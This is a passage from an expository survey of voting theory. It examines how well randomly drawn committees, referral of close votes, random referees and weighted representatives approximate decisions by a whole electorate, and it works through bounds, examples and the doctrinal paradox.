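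Referral makes more sense to someone who judges a committee by how often the majority gets its way. On the 501–499 issue, referring committee votes of 14–11 or closer lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to about 21%.

Referring close results to more randomly chosen voters needs fewer votes than referring them to everyone. For example, after a vote of 14–11 or closer, the association could draw another 150 members and count all 175 votes together. This would take 48 votes per issue on average and leave at most 3.6 extra disagreements per thousand people, compared with about 5 for a fixed committee of about 48. Most issues aren't close, and the association would collect extra votes only on those that are.

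Computer scientists have studied related problems, usually to identify the winner. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many random ballots are needed to name the winner with a chosen level of confidence, given a minimum margin of victory. For a yes-or-no issue, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 920 ballots are enough for 99% confidence if the majority leads by ten percentage points, and about 23,000 if it leads by two. Hellerstein, Liu and Schewior (2024), in *Quickly Determining Who Won an Election*, look for the order of inspecting votes that makes the result certain as quickly as possible. In a committee of 25, for example, counting can stop once thirteen members agree.

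Trying to be certain of the winner is a poor way to keep social cost low, because it requires the most votes on the closest issues, where mistakes matter least.

### Letting the rest of the population step in

In the schemes above, a fixed threshold decides when others get to vote. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, let the remaining voters decide for themselves. A random group votes first, and the organisers publish its result. Everyone else may then vote or abstain. The majority across both rounds wins, and a coin toss breaks ties.

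In the model by Gersbach and colleagues, people gain 1 if their preferred option wins and pay a cost of less than one half to vote. A subsidy covers this cost for the first group. For everyone else, voting is worthwhile only if it has a good chance of turning a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory. If the first group produces a large lead, no single opponent can overturn it, and supporters have no reason to add to it. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if the first group is large enough, nobody votes in the second round. The lead needed to discourage people from voting doesn't grow with the electorate, so a modest group can decide for a very large country while everyone keeps the right to vote.

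They call this a very strong prediction, and it depends on people voting only when they expect to make a difference. The result still holds if some people always vote, as long as there aren't too many of them compared with the first group. In a national referendum, millions of people might vote out of habit or duty. Their votes would then far outnumber those from the first round, and the scheme would become an ordinary referendum, with the first round serving only as an unusually good poll.

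Oregon has combined a small panel with a vote by everyone in another way. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, described by Flanigan and Volić, a panel studies a ballot measure, questions advocates and experts, and writes a statement for voters. Everyone can still vote on every measure, so the panel saves people some reading but doesn't reduce the number of votes.

### How casting votes and defaults add up

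A chair's casting vote can mean two things. If the chair of a 25-member committee votes only when the other 24 are tied, the chair has no extra power. The result is always the same as if all 25 had voted, because the chair's vote could not overturn a lead of two or more.

A chair who votes like everyone else and then votes again in a tie has extra power. On a committee of two, such a chair decides everything. If a lottery picks the chair from the members, the expected social cost is the same as with a coin toss, because half of a tied committee is on each side and the chair is equally likely to belong to either. But the second vote favors the same person in every tie, unlike separate coin tosses. With 24 members and forty evenly divided issues, the committee would tie on about six, and one person would settle them all. A chair chosen for seniority could also be consistently unrepresentative,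 which may raise the expected cost as well.

A fixed default creates a similar pattern. Suppose 60% of the association supports each of forty proposals, and a fresh committee of 24 votes on each one. About four votes end in a tie. If a coin flip breaks ties, about 6.5 of the forty proposals fail overall, and if ties preserve the status quo, about 8.5 fail. The extra mistakes all preserve existing arrangements, so they repeatedly benefit people who are content with the present. If 60% had opposed each proposal instead, the same default would have prevented two mistakes. On an agenda split evenly between these two kinds of proposal, the default therefore does as well as a coin on average.

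There is still a case for keeping the status quo in a tie. Supporters of the journal can propose it again next year, but the association can't easily reopen a journal it closed on a coin toss. Social cost as defined here also leaves out the trouble of making a change. But whoever words the question may get to choose the default. If the workshop has no established format, "Should we meet online?" and "Should we meet in person?" lead to opposite results in a tie.

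Members who distrust a coin, or the person tossing it, can play a number game instead. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) replaces the random choice of a voter with a sum of integers that the voters submit. In a two-way tie, one member from each side could secretly write down 0 or 1, and yes would win if the sum is even. As long as at least one of them chooses at random, both options have an equal chance. They have to reveal their numbers at the same time, because a member who saw the other's number first could decide the result.

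### A random referee

The third random voter is also useful when there are more than two options. If the association must divide its budget, two random members will probably propose different budgets, and a third can choose between them. Fain, Goel and colleagues call this procedure Random Referee in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (2018). On a yes-or-no issue in a large population, it is equivalent to a committee of three.

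Fain and colleagues measure costs by distance, as Anshelevich and Postl do, and call the resulting worst-case ratio distortion. They prove that Random Referee has a distortion of at most 4.583. This guarantee is weaker than that of letting a single random voter decide, which has a distortion of at most 3, but Random Referee better limits the risk of a terrible result. They measure this risk by averaging the square of the ratio, so that large losses count much more heavily. For Random Referee, this average never exceeds 21. No procedure that only asks people for a fixed number of favorites can guarantee any such limit when the number of options is unbounded, even if it asks every voter.

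When one person among a thousand dissents, the average squared ratio is about 999 with a single random voter and about 4 with Random Referee. Under Random Referee, the dissenter's option wins only if the lottery draws the dissenter at least twice, which can happen because this version allows repeated draws.

The proof uses the fact that any two of the three voters can secure a good result if both are close to the best option. If both are proposers, the referee chooses between two good options. If one is a proposer and the other is the referee, the referee will reject the good proposal only for one at least as close to the referee's own position.

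*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) replaces the referee with a larger electorate. Members either apply to make a proposal or vote later. A lottery selects two of the proposals, and the voters decide between them by majority. With suitable default options, this can select the option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, if there is one. This accuracy again requires a large vote, whereas the referee method needs only the referee's vote.

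## What changes when issues have many options or depend on one another?

The yes-or-no model can't describe an association that has to pick a city for its workshop or divide a budget among twenty projects. With more than two options, a random committee can still come close to the best result for everyone, though it may need more members. If the questions are logically linked, a vote by everyone can produce contradictory decisions, which don't give a clear standard for judging a committee.

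### Voters and options as points

Caragiannis and colleagues, like Anshelevich and Postl, place voters and options in a space and measure how bad the chosen option is for a voter by its distance from that voter. This distance could be the length of the journey to a workshop or the degree of disagreement with a policy. The main restriction is that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). A committee picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. The yes-or-no model is a special case in which each option is a complete set of decisions, and a voter's distance from it is the number of decisions the voter disagrees with.

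Their worked example has ten voters, three options and a random committee of two. There are 45 possible pairs.

| Option | Total distance to all ten voters | Pairs that would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 17 |
| Second | 39 | 18 |
| Third | 49 | 10 |

Only 18 of the 45 pairs choose the best option. The expected social cost is $(17\cdot101+18\cdot39+10\cdot49)/45\approx64.6$, about 1.66 times the lowest possible cost of 39. In the worst case, the drawn pair chooses the option with cost 101, and the ratio is 2.59.

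### Why a lottery beats an appointed committee

Suppose somebody appoints the association's 25 committee members knowing where all thousand voters stand, but not what the options will be. If every two voters are at distance 2 from each other, every possible committee looks equally good. Then two options appear. Option A is just under 3 away from each committee member and just under 5 away from everyone else. Option B is 3 away from each committee member but only 1 away from everyone else. The committee slightly prefers A. A's social cost is about $25\cdot3+975\cdot5=4950$, while B's is $25\cdot3+975\cdot1=1050$, so the ratio is about 4.7. It approaches 5 as the committee becomes a smaller share of the population. No method of appointment can rule out this outcome, and careless appointment can lead to a much higher ratio.

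Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, the expected social cost is at most $3-\tfrac{2k}{n}$ times the lowest possible.

To see where the 3 comes from, let $c$ be the best option for the population and $a$ the committee's choice. The committee members as a group lose nothing from choosing $a$, or they wouldn't have chosen it. Each of the $n-k$ outsiders is at most $d(c,a)$ further from $a$ than from $c$, where $d(c,a)$ is the distance between the two options. By the triangle inequality, $d(c,a)$ is at most any member's distance to $c$ plus the same member's distance to $a$. Averaged over the committee, the second distance is no larger than the first, so $d(c,a)$ is at most twice the members' average distance to $c$. With equal chances of a seat, this average is, in expectation, the same as the population's, $SC(c)/n$. The expected social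 cost is therefore at most

$$SC(c)+2(n-k)\cdot\frac{SC(c)}{n}=\Big(3-\frac{2k}{n}\Big)SC(c).$$

For $k=1$, this is the bound that Anshelevich and Postl found for a single random voter. An appointed committee would need to include at least a quarter of the population to match it. But the bound hardly improves with committee size, going from 2.998 for one member of the association to 2.95 for 25.

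No one can prove a better bound without limiting the number of options. Suppose every possible committee has its own favorite option, at distance 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else, and a compromise lies just over 3 away from everybody. Whichever committee the lottery draws will reject the compromise in favor of its own option. For 25 members out of a thousand voters, this takes about $5\times10^{49}$ favorite options, so the example has little bearing on a choice between six cities.

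### More options need only slightly more members

With $m$ options, a random committee of $k$ members, where $k$ is on the order of $\ln(m/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, has an expected social cost within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, regardless of population size. A bad option can win only if it beats the best option in the committee's vote, and the probability of this falls exponentially with $k\varepsilon^2$. There are up to $m-1$ bad options, so each one's chance of winning must be at most about $\varepsilon/m$, which is why $k$ includes the factor $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$. Options with more than 73 times the social cost of the best need a separate argument, as very small minorities did in the yes-or-no proof. Such an option can win only if at least a third of the committee comes from the few voters who are far from the best option.

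For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof's constants give about 12,000 committee members for ten options and 17,700 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many options requires less than one and a half times as many members. These numbers are useless for planning because the association has only a thousand members. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order of $\ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$ for very large $m$, which holds for every way of selecting a committee. Its constant is 3,600 times smaller than the one in the upper bound, so the required committee size remains uncertain even though its growth rate is well established.

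Forty yes-or-no issues allow $2^{40}$ complete sets of decisions. If we applied the theorem to these sets, the recommended committee size would grow with the number of issues. The earlier bound of order $1/\sqrt k$ avoids this growth because the total cost is the sum of the costs on each issue.

Giving every member an equal chance of a seat does not guarantee this kind of accuracy. Suppose 500 members of the association stand at 0 on a line and 500 at 1, and a coin toss puts one entire camp on the committee, so everyone has a 50% chance of a seat. If the options are at 1 and just to the right of −1, the camp at 0 picks the second, whose total distance from all members is about 1,500, compared with 500 for the first. The camp at 1 picks the first, so the chosen option's total distance is on average nearly 2 times the best possible, even with a committee of 500 and only two options. A committee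 of 500 drawn uniformly at random would almost always contain a good mix of both camps.

All these results assume that the committee finds the option with the smallest total distance to its members, so members have to report how strongly they feel as well as what they prefer. If members only rank the options, Caragiannis and colleagues can guarantee a ratio of $3+\varepsilon$ with a committee of the same order of size, or a somewhat lower ratio with a randomised voting rule. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) has since lowered the best known guarantee for randomised rules.

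### A lottery without terrible draws

Fair Greedy Capture, a method Ebadian and Micha introduced in 2024, removes the small risk of a disastrous draw while giving everyone the same chance of a seat.

For 25 seats among a thousand voters, it works with groups of $1000/25=40$. A ball grows around every voter at the same speed until one of the balls contains 40 people. The method draws one of the 40 at random for the committee and sets the other 39 aside. It then repeats this with the remaining voters until it has filled the seats. (If the numbers don't divide evenly, a further lottery fills the last places.)

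In the earlier case of 987 people who agree with one another and thirteen like-minded dissenters, the first 24 groups contain only members of the majority. The last group contains the other 27 majority members and all thirteen dissenters, so at most one dissenter can get onto the committee.

Every committee of three or more members that Fair Greedy Capture can draw chooses an option whose social cost is at most 127 times the lowest possible. Suppose the committee picks an option at distance $D$ from the best one. If more than $\tfrac{19}{21}$ of the $n$ voters were within $D/12$ of the best option, the method would have given them at least two thirds of the seats, and the committee would have chosen that option. So at least $\tfrac{2}{21}$ of the voters are $D/12$ or more away, and the best option has a social cost of at least $\tfrac{2n}{21}\cdot\tfrac{D}{12}=\tfrac{nD}{126}$. The committee's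 choice adds at most $D$ per voter, or $nD$ in total. This is at most 126 times the best option's social cost, so the total is at most 127 times it.

A factor of 127 is large, but it doesn't grow with the population, whereas the worst uniform draw gets worse without limit. The example with options A and B shows that no method can guarantee a factor much below 5 for every small committee. The true factor for Fair Greedy Capture is unknown. On average, it also comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost, and a committee size of order $\ln(m/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^3$ is proven to be enough for this.

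Caragiannis and colleagues compared uniform draws with Fair Greedy Capture on 32,561 records from a 1994 United States population survey and 2,498 Austrian responses to the 2018 European Social Survey. They measured the distance between two people by randomly weighted differences in characteristics such as sex and education, and used the people themselves as the options. As committees grew to 40 members, the average ratio fell quickly towards 1 under both methods. Fair Greedy Capture did consistently better with three or more members. Uniform draws still produced outliers, especially in the American data, where about 8.3% of the people had identical characteristics and some committees included too few of them.

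These tests measure whether the person closest to the committee is also close to the population, not whether people with similar characteristics want the same policies. The method's guarantee depends on the organisers knowing the relevant distances. Brustle and colleagues prefer uniform draws because people's wants are hard to observe or check before selection. A uniform draw is also safer for an association that doesn't know next year's questions, because a lottery designed around the wrong characteristics would protect against the wrong outliers.

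### Dividing a budget

Brustle and colleagues let each of $m$ projects receive any amount from nothing to full funding, within a total budget. They assume that each person assigns every allocation a cost between 0 and 1, which never rises when projects get more money and never changes by more than the total change in funding. A random committee with on the order of $m\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ members then chooses an allocation whose expected cost per person is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible.

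The lower bound comes from an example in which projects come in pairs, each person cares about only one project, and one project in each pair has slightly more supporters than the other. With twenty projects, only about ten members of a 100-person committee care about each pair, whereas all 100 would have an opinion on a yes-or-no issue. To find the more popular project in most pairs, the committee needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ members per pair, so $m/\varepsilon^2$ in all.

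The guarantee allows an absolute error of $\varepsilon$, and no committee size can make the error purely proportional. Suppose that 999 people are happy with any budget and one person badly wants a particular project. The best budget funds that project and leaves nobody dissatisfied. A committee without this person might fund something else, and the resulting dissatisfaction would exceed any multiple of the minimum, which is zero.

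Real committees may also run out of time, or their members may bargain strategically. Brustle and colleagues therefore allow the committee's budget to cost its own members up to $\rho$ times their lowest possible cost, plus $\tau$. The expected cost for the population is then at most $\rho$ times its own lowest cost, plus $\tau+\varepsilon$. If a committee settles for a budget that is 20% worse for its members than the best they could have found, the population's result is at most 20% worse too, apart from the sampling error. The committee's own mistakes carry over without growing. (A similar result holds for fairness to groups.)

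### Choosing a site

If a workshop could take place anywhere on a map, the number of options $m is infinite, and the bound with $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$ gives no finite committee size. Brustle and colleagues replace the number of options with the dimension $t$ of the space, which is 2 for a map. A committee with on the order of $t\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ members is enough to come within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest social cost. Their lower bound, of order $t/\varepsilon^2$, is nearly the same.

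They also give a more practical result, with explicit constants, on how far from the best site the committee's choice is likely to be. If the average voter is at distance $r$ from the best site, the chance that the committee picks a site more than $Tr$ away from it is at most

$$\Big(\frac{4(T-1)}{T^2}\Big)^{k/2}$$

for any $T>2$. If members of the association would travel 100 kilometres to the best site on average, a committee of 25 will choose a site within 400 kilometres of it at least 97% of the time. For 99%, it needs 33 members. Neither the number of voters nor the number of possible sites matters.

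There is no such guarantee for $T=2$. If voters split almost evenly between two cities, their average distance $r$ to the slightly better city is about half the distance between the two, so the other city is about $2r$ away from it. Any small committee will pick that other city nearly half the time, but this mistake barely increases the average distance, as with a 501–499 vote.

### When majorities contradict one another

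In all these examples, the population has a best option. When questions are linked, however, the majority's answers may contradict one another and so not form a possible option. *Judgment aggregation* (List 2012) presents the original example, from Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a contractual obligation and the defendant broke it.

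| | Obligation? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, majorities find that there was an obligation and a breach, yet reject the conclusion that the defendant is liable. This is called the doctrinal paradox. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

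*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example, in which three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet two employees accept each premise, so a vote on the premises would commit all three to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

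The same thing can happen with numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. The median estimates of the first two multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

List and Pettit prove that no other voting rule can fix this problem while keeping the main features of majority voting. Suppose a rule accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats everyone equally, and decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, in the same way for all propositions. On any agenda that includes two independent propositions and their conjunction, such a rule will sometimes give an inconsistent or incomplete result.

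Majority votes on some linked questions never contradict each other. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, give the example of an inheritance tax, where 20% of people want no tax, 35% want a rate of 10% and 45% want 50%. Majorities want a tax of at least 10% and reject anything higher, which is consistent. This always holds when the questions ask where to stop on a single scale. It is less clear how often majorities contradict each other on other linked questions, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that the paradox's practical importance is uncertain.

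### What can replace direct voting as the benchmark?

The natural fix is to count disagreements as before but allow only consistent sets of decisions. Nehring and colleagues call this the median rule. It gives the same result as majority voting whenever the majority decisions are consistent. The totals for the court are as follows.

| Obligation, breach, liable | Consistent? | Total disagreements |
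|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no (the majorities) | No | 3 |
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | Yes | 4 |
| No, yes, no | Yes | 4 |
| No, no, no | Yes | 5 |

The old benchmark of 3 cannot be achieved. The lowest possible score is 4, and three different verdicts tie for it, each matching one judge's view. One judge drawn by lot would therefore always achieve the lowest score, while a vote by all three on every question produces no usable verdict.

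A larger committee doesn't avoid the problem if it votes question by question. Suppose a third of a large population holds each judge's view. A random committee of three will contradict itself 22% of the time, and a committee of 25 about 88% of the time. The larger committee does so more often because it resembles the population more closely, and the population's own majority votes contradict each other.

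A committee that uses the median rule does much better. Each consistent set of decisions can be treated as an option in the distance model, with the number of disagreements as the distance, so the results of Caragiannis and colleagues apply. On average, a large enough random committee comes as close as we like to the lowest social cost that any consistent set of decisions can achieve. That lowest cost can still serve as the benchmark, but more than one set of decisions may now achieve it.

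That leaves room for manipulation. A committee can also vote on the questions in sequence and skip any that its earlier decisions have settled. If the court starts with obligation and breach, the defendant is liable. If it starts with liability, the defendant is not liable, and the court then has to conclude that there was no breach if it votes next on obligation, or no obligation if it votes next on breach. Nehring and colleagues show that whenever the majorities are inconsistent, the result depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can influence the verdict, whether a committee or the whole electorate votes.

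Voting on each issue separately can produce a bad result even when the issues aren't logically linked, if voters care about the combination of outcomes. *Voting Theory and Fair Division* (Pacuit, 2012) gives an example in which thirteen voters decide three proposals. Each proposal fails by seven votes to six, although none of the thirteen wanted to reject all three. This outcome is fine if voters count their losses one proposal at a time. But if each voter cares only about getting their exact preferred combination, it disappoints all thirteen, while three other combinations would each have satisfied three voters.

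When questions are linked, twenty-five committee members meeting together can compare complete packages, notice that their decisions conflict and reconsider one of them. A thousand voters can't do this on a ballot with a separate yes or no for each of forty questions, and they can't rank $2^{40}$ packages. So a committee might do better on linked questions than direct voting as people actually practise it, whereas it can't do better when preferences are separable.

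The case against the committee also becomes stronger, because its members have more discretion. When a yes-or-no issue stands alone, a voter can check the committee's decision against a poll. When questions are linked, every consistent verdict may go against the majority on at least one of them, so the committee can defend several different verdicts. Fixing the voting rule and the order of questions before drawing the members would remove much of this discretion. It wouldn't help with questions of fact, such as whether the defendant broke the contract, because the verdict that disagrees least with the voters can still be wrong.

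## Should members count for more if they resemble more voters?

So far, every committee member has had one vote. The association could instead give each member one vote for every voter whose views are closer to theirs than to any other member's, so a member with typical opinions would count for more than one with unusual opinions. On a single yes-or-no issue, this makes a small committee almost as good as a full vote, but over a long agenda it can do real damage because one like-minded group may end up with nearly all the votes.

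*Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy* (Soh Voutsa, 2020) traces the idea of weighting members this way to a proposal by Sterne from 1871. In the version that Meir and colleagues study, a lottery draws $k$ members as before. Each voter has one unit of weight, which goes to the member who agrees with them on the most issues or is split equally among members who tie. The committee then decides each issue by a majority of the weight.

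### Almost perfect for one issue

Suppose 600 members of the association want the journal and 400 don't, but by bad luck only two of the 25 committee members want it. With equal votes, the journal loses 23 to 2. If the votes are weighted, those two members together count for all 600 supporters, and the journal wins 600 to 400.

A weighted committee therefore makes the wrong decision on a single issue only if nobody on it holds the majority view. If the minority's share is $p$, the chance of this is at most $p^k$, so the ratio of expected to lowest social cost is at most

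$$1+p^{k-1}(1-2p).$$

The worst split is $p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2k}$, where the excess over 1 is $\frac{1}{k\,2^{k-1}}\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{k-1}$. Each extra member more than halves it.

| Members | Worst ratio, equal votes | Worst ratio, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.037 |
| 11 | 1.13 | 1.00003 |
| 25 | 1.08 | 1.000000001 |

However, all thousand voters had to reveal which members they agree with about the journal, which amounts to voting on it. For a single issue, the weighted committee gives the same result as a referendum, except when no member supports the winning side. It saves effort only if voters can be matched with a member once and keep that match for many issues.

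With a few issues, this still works. Three yes-or-no issues allow eight combinations of opinions. If all eight are present on the committee, every voter has a perfect match and the committee reproduces the full vote exactly. Meir and colleagues analyse the case where all $m$ issues divide the population in the same proportion and a voter's opinion on one says nothing about their opinion on another. Their proof bounds the excess by

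$$m\,2^{m+1}\,e^{-k/(2m)^m}.$$

This bound falls exponentially with $k$, but much more slowly as issues are added. Guaranteeing an excess below 1% under the bound takes about 120 members for two issues, 1,800 for three and a million for five. The true requirements are probably lower, but no committee can contain all of the trillion or so combinations that forty issues allow.

### How a bloc collects the votes

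Voters without a perfect match have to settle for the nearest member, who may be a poor guide to what most people want. Meir and colleagues show this with a population of two groups. The numbers here are a worked example of their construction.

The association has a thousand members and faces a thousand issues, and the majority wants a no on every issue. Of the members, 750 are scattered, and each of them wants a yes on a different random set of about 100 issues. The other 250 form a bloc with identical opinions and want a yes on 50 issues.

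Two scattered voters disagree on about 180 issues, because each has nearly 100 unusual opinions the other doesn't share. A scattered voter and a bloc member disagree on only about 140, since the bloc has fewer unusual opinions. So every scattered voter agrees with the bloc on more issues than with almost any other scattered voter.

A committee of 25 will typically have six members from the bloc and 19 scattered ones. The scattered members keep their own votes, since each is their own closest member. Almost all the other votes go to the six bloc members, who end up with about 981 of the 1,000 votes and decide everything.

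On the 50 issues where the bloc wants a yes, 250 bloc members and about 75 scattered voters get their way, and 675 people lose. In a full vote, only 325 would have lost. The extra 350 losers on each issue add 17,500 disagreements across the 50 issues. This brings the total to 105,000, compared with 87,500 under a full vote, a ratio of 1.2. An ordinary committee of 25 with equal votes would get these issues wrong only about 3% of the time and raise the total by less than 1%.

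A larger committee doesn't help, because the bloc needs only one seat to collect the votes. A committee of 25 already has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one bloc member.

Meir and colleagues push the example further by making unusual opinions very rare and the two groups almost equally conventional. If scattered voters are three quarters of the population, the ratio is then at least

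$$\frac32-\frac12\left(\frac34\right)^k.$$

For $k=1$ this expression is 9/8, and since it rises with $k$, they state 9/8 as a lower bound for every committee size. It gives 1.29 for three members and almost 1.5 for 25. Shrinking the bloc as the committee grows raises the bound further, to about 1.74 for 25 members, and it approaches 2 for very large committees.

### Can a cleverer use of similarity do better?

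Giving all of a voter's weight to the nearest member is crude, but Meir and colleagues prove that refinements based on the distances between voters don't help in the worst case. Such a refinement could spread a voter's weight over several members according to how close they are, or make the lottery favor people with typical views. The result covers any method that chooses $k$ members and their voting rule using only these distances, meaning the number of issues on which each pair of voters disagrees, and then decides each issue from the members' votes on that issue alone. If the number of issues is unlimited, the method's approximation ratio is at least as high as that of a plain random committee of the same size.

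Giving more weight to members who resemble more voters does not help in the following five-person association. It faces ten issues, one for each possible pair of people, and on each issue that pair wants a yes and the other three want a no. Any two people disagree on exactly six issues, so the distances between people don't show who is typical. Every committee of three gets exactly three issues wrong, the ones where both dissenters have seats. The social cost is therefore $7\cdot2+3\cdot3=23$ instead of the minimum of 20, a ratio of 1.15, whoever the three are. Giving one member most of the weight raises the ratio to 1.2, because that member then decides alone and gets four issues wrong.

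A method that always decides no would do perfectly on this table. But if everyone's opinions are reversed, the distances stay the same, so the method still decides no and gets all ten issues wrong, for a ratio of 1.5. Because the distances can't distinguish the two tables, the method can do no better than follow the majority of the committee.

For larger populations, the proof uses one issue for every possible ordering of the voters. In the association of a thousand, this number has 2,568 digits. The difficulty doesn't require that many issues, because independent random opinions make the distances nearly equal with far fewer.

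The theorem holds only if the method's information is limited in some way. An organiser who knew everyone's preferences could work out the majority's decisions and instruct a committee of one to adopt them. The theorem also concerns only the average over the lottery, so it doesn't rule out using distances to prevent disastrous draws, as Fair Greedy Capture does. Finally, it concerns the worst table of preferences, and similarity can be very informative when opinions have a helpful structure.

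### Choosing the single most representative voter

The extreme form of weighting gives one person all the votes. Endriss and Grandi compare two ways to choose that person in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*. The average-voter rule picks the ballot that has the fewest total disagreements with all voters. The majority-voter rule picks the ballot closest to the majority's decisions.

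The average-voter and majority-voter rules can give very different results. In one example with 23 voters and five issues, the majority decisions have a social cost of 46. The average-voter rule comes close, at 48, while the majority-voter rule picks a ballot with a social cost of 65. That ballot differs from the majority decisions on only one issue, but 21 of the 23 voters disagree with it on that issue.

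Both rules always cost less than twice the minimum. For the average-voter rule, this follows from the earlier result on a single random voter, because the best ballot costs no more than the average ballot, which costs at most $2-\tfrac2n$ times the minimum. No way of choosing a single voter can guarantee a smaller multiple. For example, if each of a thousand members proposes a project and wants only that one funded, the majority funds nothing, at a cost of 1,000, while adopting any single member's ballot costs 1,998.

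In the worst case, careful selection is no better than a lottery, even though it needs everyone's ballot. Its main advantage is on linked questions, where separate majority votes can contradict one another. Adopting a consistent voter's ballot avoids contradictions, and finding the best such ballot takes little computation, whereas finding the best of all consistent sets of decisions can be extremely hard.

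### When similarity is a good guide

Opinions sometimes lie along a single line, such as how high the membership fee should be. Suppose the median voter in the association wants a fee of €50, and three committee members want €30, €40 and €55. If the members have equal votes, the middle proposal of €40 wins. If each member's vote is instead weighted by the number of voters whose views are closest to theirs, the third member represents everyone who wants more than €47.50. That is more than half the association, so the fee is €55, which is closer than €40 to what the median voter wants.

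*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) proves that, on a line, the weighted middle position is always that of the member closest to the population's middle, so weighting never makes the outcome worse. If opinions are spread symmetrically, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/k^2$ instead of $1/k$. Weighting is less dependable if the committee takes the average of its members' proposals. When the population is spread evenly between €0 and €100, members who want €25, €25 and €100 average exactly €50, the population's average, with equal votes, but about €53 with weights.

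For many yes-or-no issues, Cohensius and colleagues assume that each person disagrees with the majority at their own rate, which is the same on every issue. With enough issues, everyone who usually agrees with the majority picks the committee member who disagrees with it least often, and that member then decides everything. Whether this is good depends on the size of the committee. The following figures come from their formulas, with rates spread evenly between zero and two thirds.

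| Members | Decisions against the majority, equal votes | Decisions against the majority, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 25 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 0.65% |

The most conventional member of a small committee is more reliable than the group as a whole, but in a large committee, relying on that member alone discards too much information from the hundred others.

Cohensius and colleagues also tested weighting on real data, including approval ballots from the 2002 French presidential election, preferences between kinds of sushi, and students' course choices. Weighting reduced the error in every dataset, except for very small committees in the French data. The most conventional members received more weight, but none became a dictator. These results are encouraging, but each test used only 15 or 16 issues, all on the same subject. An association that votes on workshops, fees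 and journals has less reason to expect people who agree on one to agree on the others.

In *Weighted representative democracy*, Pivato and Soh (2020) propose a legislature in which voters choose their own representatives, and prove that its decisions will almost certainly match those of a referendum if the electorate is large enough. In the version that Soh Voutsa describes, a legislator's weight is the number of her supporters times $2a-1$, where $a$ is the average rate at which they agree with her. A legislator with 100 supporters who agree with her 80% of the time therefore has a weight of 60. In a referendum, about 80 of those supporters would vote with her and 20 against, which would also give her side a lead of about 60.

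The proof assumes that her supporters disagree with her independently, so that there are about 20 dissenters on every issue. It also assumes that near-ties are very unlikely in the electorate. The bloc example violates the first assumption. Scattered voters agree with the bloc 86% of the time, but their disagreements are concentrated on the same 50 issues, where about 90% of them oppose it. Reducing the bloc's weight by the factor $2a-1$ barely matters when it has nearly all the votes. A larger electorate wouldn't help either, since it would contain more scattered voters who disagree with the bloc on those same issues.

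Whether to weight members therefore depends largely on how followers disagree with their representatives. Disagreements scattered across the agenda cancel out, but if followers tend to disagree with their representative on the same questions, weighting magnifies the resulting mistakes.

### Letting voters move their weight

Followers who disagree with their representative on an issue could give their votes to a different representative for that issue. *Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024) proposes a system in which each voter's weight is spread evenly over all the representatives by default. Voters can redirect their own share, either for the whole term or for a single issue. If nobody does, the representatives have equal votes. If every voter always gives their share to a representative who agrees with them, the result is the same as under direct voting.

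They simulated 301 voters, 21 elected representatives and 150 issues, with every opinion decided by a coin flip. Redirecting votes once for the whole term had no visible benefit, whether voters chose their favorite representative, their top three or everyone they approved of. Redirecting them issue by issue had little effect when fewer than 20% of people took part, but a clear improvement began at 30 to 40%. At 80%, agreement with the majority was almost 20% higher, and at 100% it was complete.

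Coin-flip opinions are a hard test for fixed weights, because agreement on one issue doesn't help predict agreement on the next. They also produce very close votes, with an average lead of only about 14 among 301 voters. Even a legislature that goes against the majority on 40% of issues therefore adds at most about 4% to the social cost. This makes the simulation a better measure of how often the majority gets its way than of how many people end up disappointed.

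Meir and colleagues say their theorem covers this proposal. But voters who look for a representative who agrees with them on the issue at hand are using more than overall distances, so the theorem doesn't rule out the improvement. Voters who redirect their votes on every issue do, however, need an opinion on every issue, and the committee was supposed to spare them that effort.

Uneven participation is another danger. Suppose 600 members of the association want the journal and 400 don't. If all 400 opponents redirect their votes to representatives who agree with them and none of the supporters redirect theirs, the journal needs 21 of the 25 representatives to pass. With 20, its supporters' default votes give it only 480 out of 1,000. Under equal votes, 13 representatives would be enough.

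### Who gains by misreporting their views?

An unweighted random committee gives nobody a reason to lie about their opinions. Opinions don't affect who is drawn, and a member who votes against their own wishes on an issue can only help the side they oppose. Meir and colleagues point out that weighting can give people a reason to lie, because stated opinions determine how much each member's vote counts.

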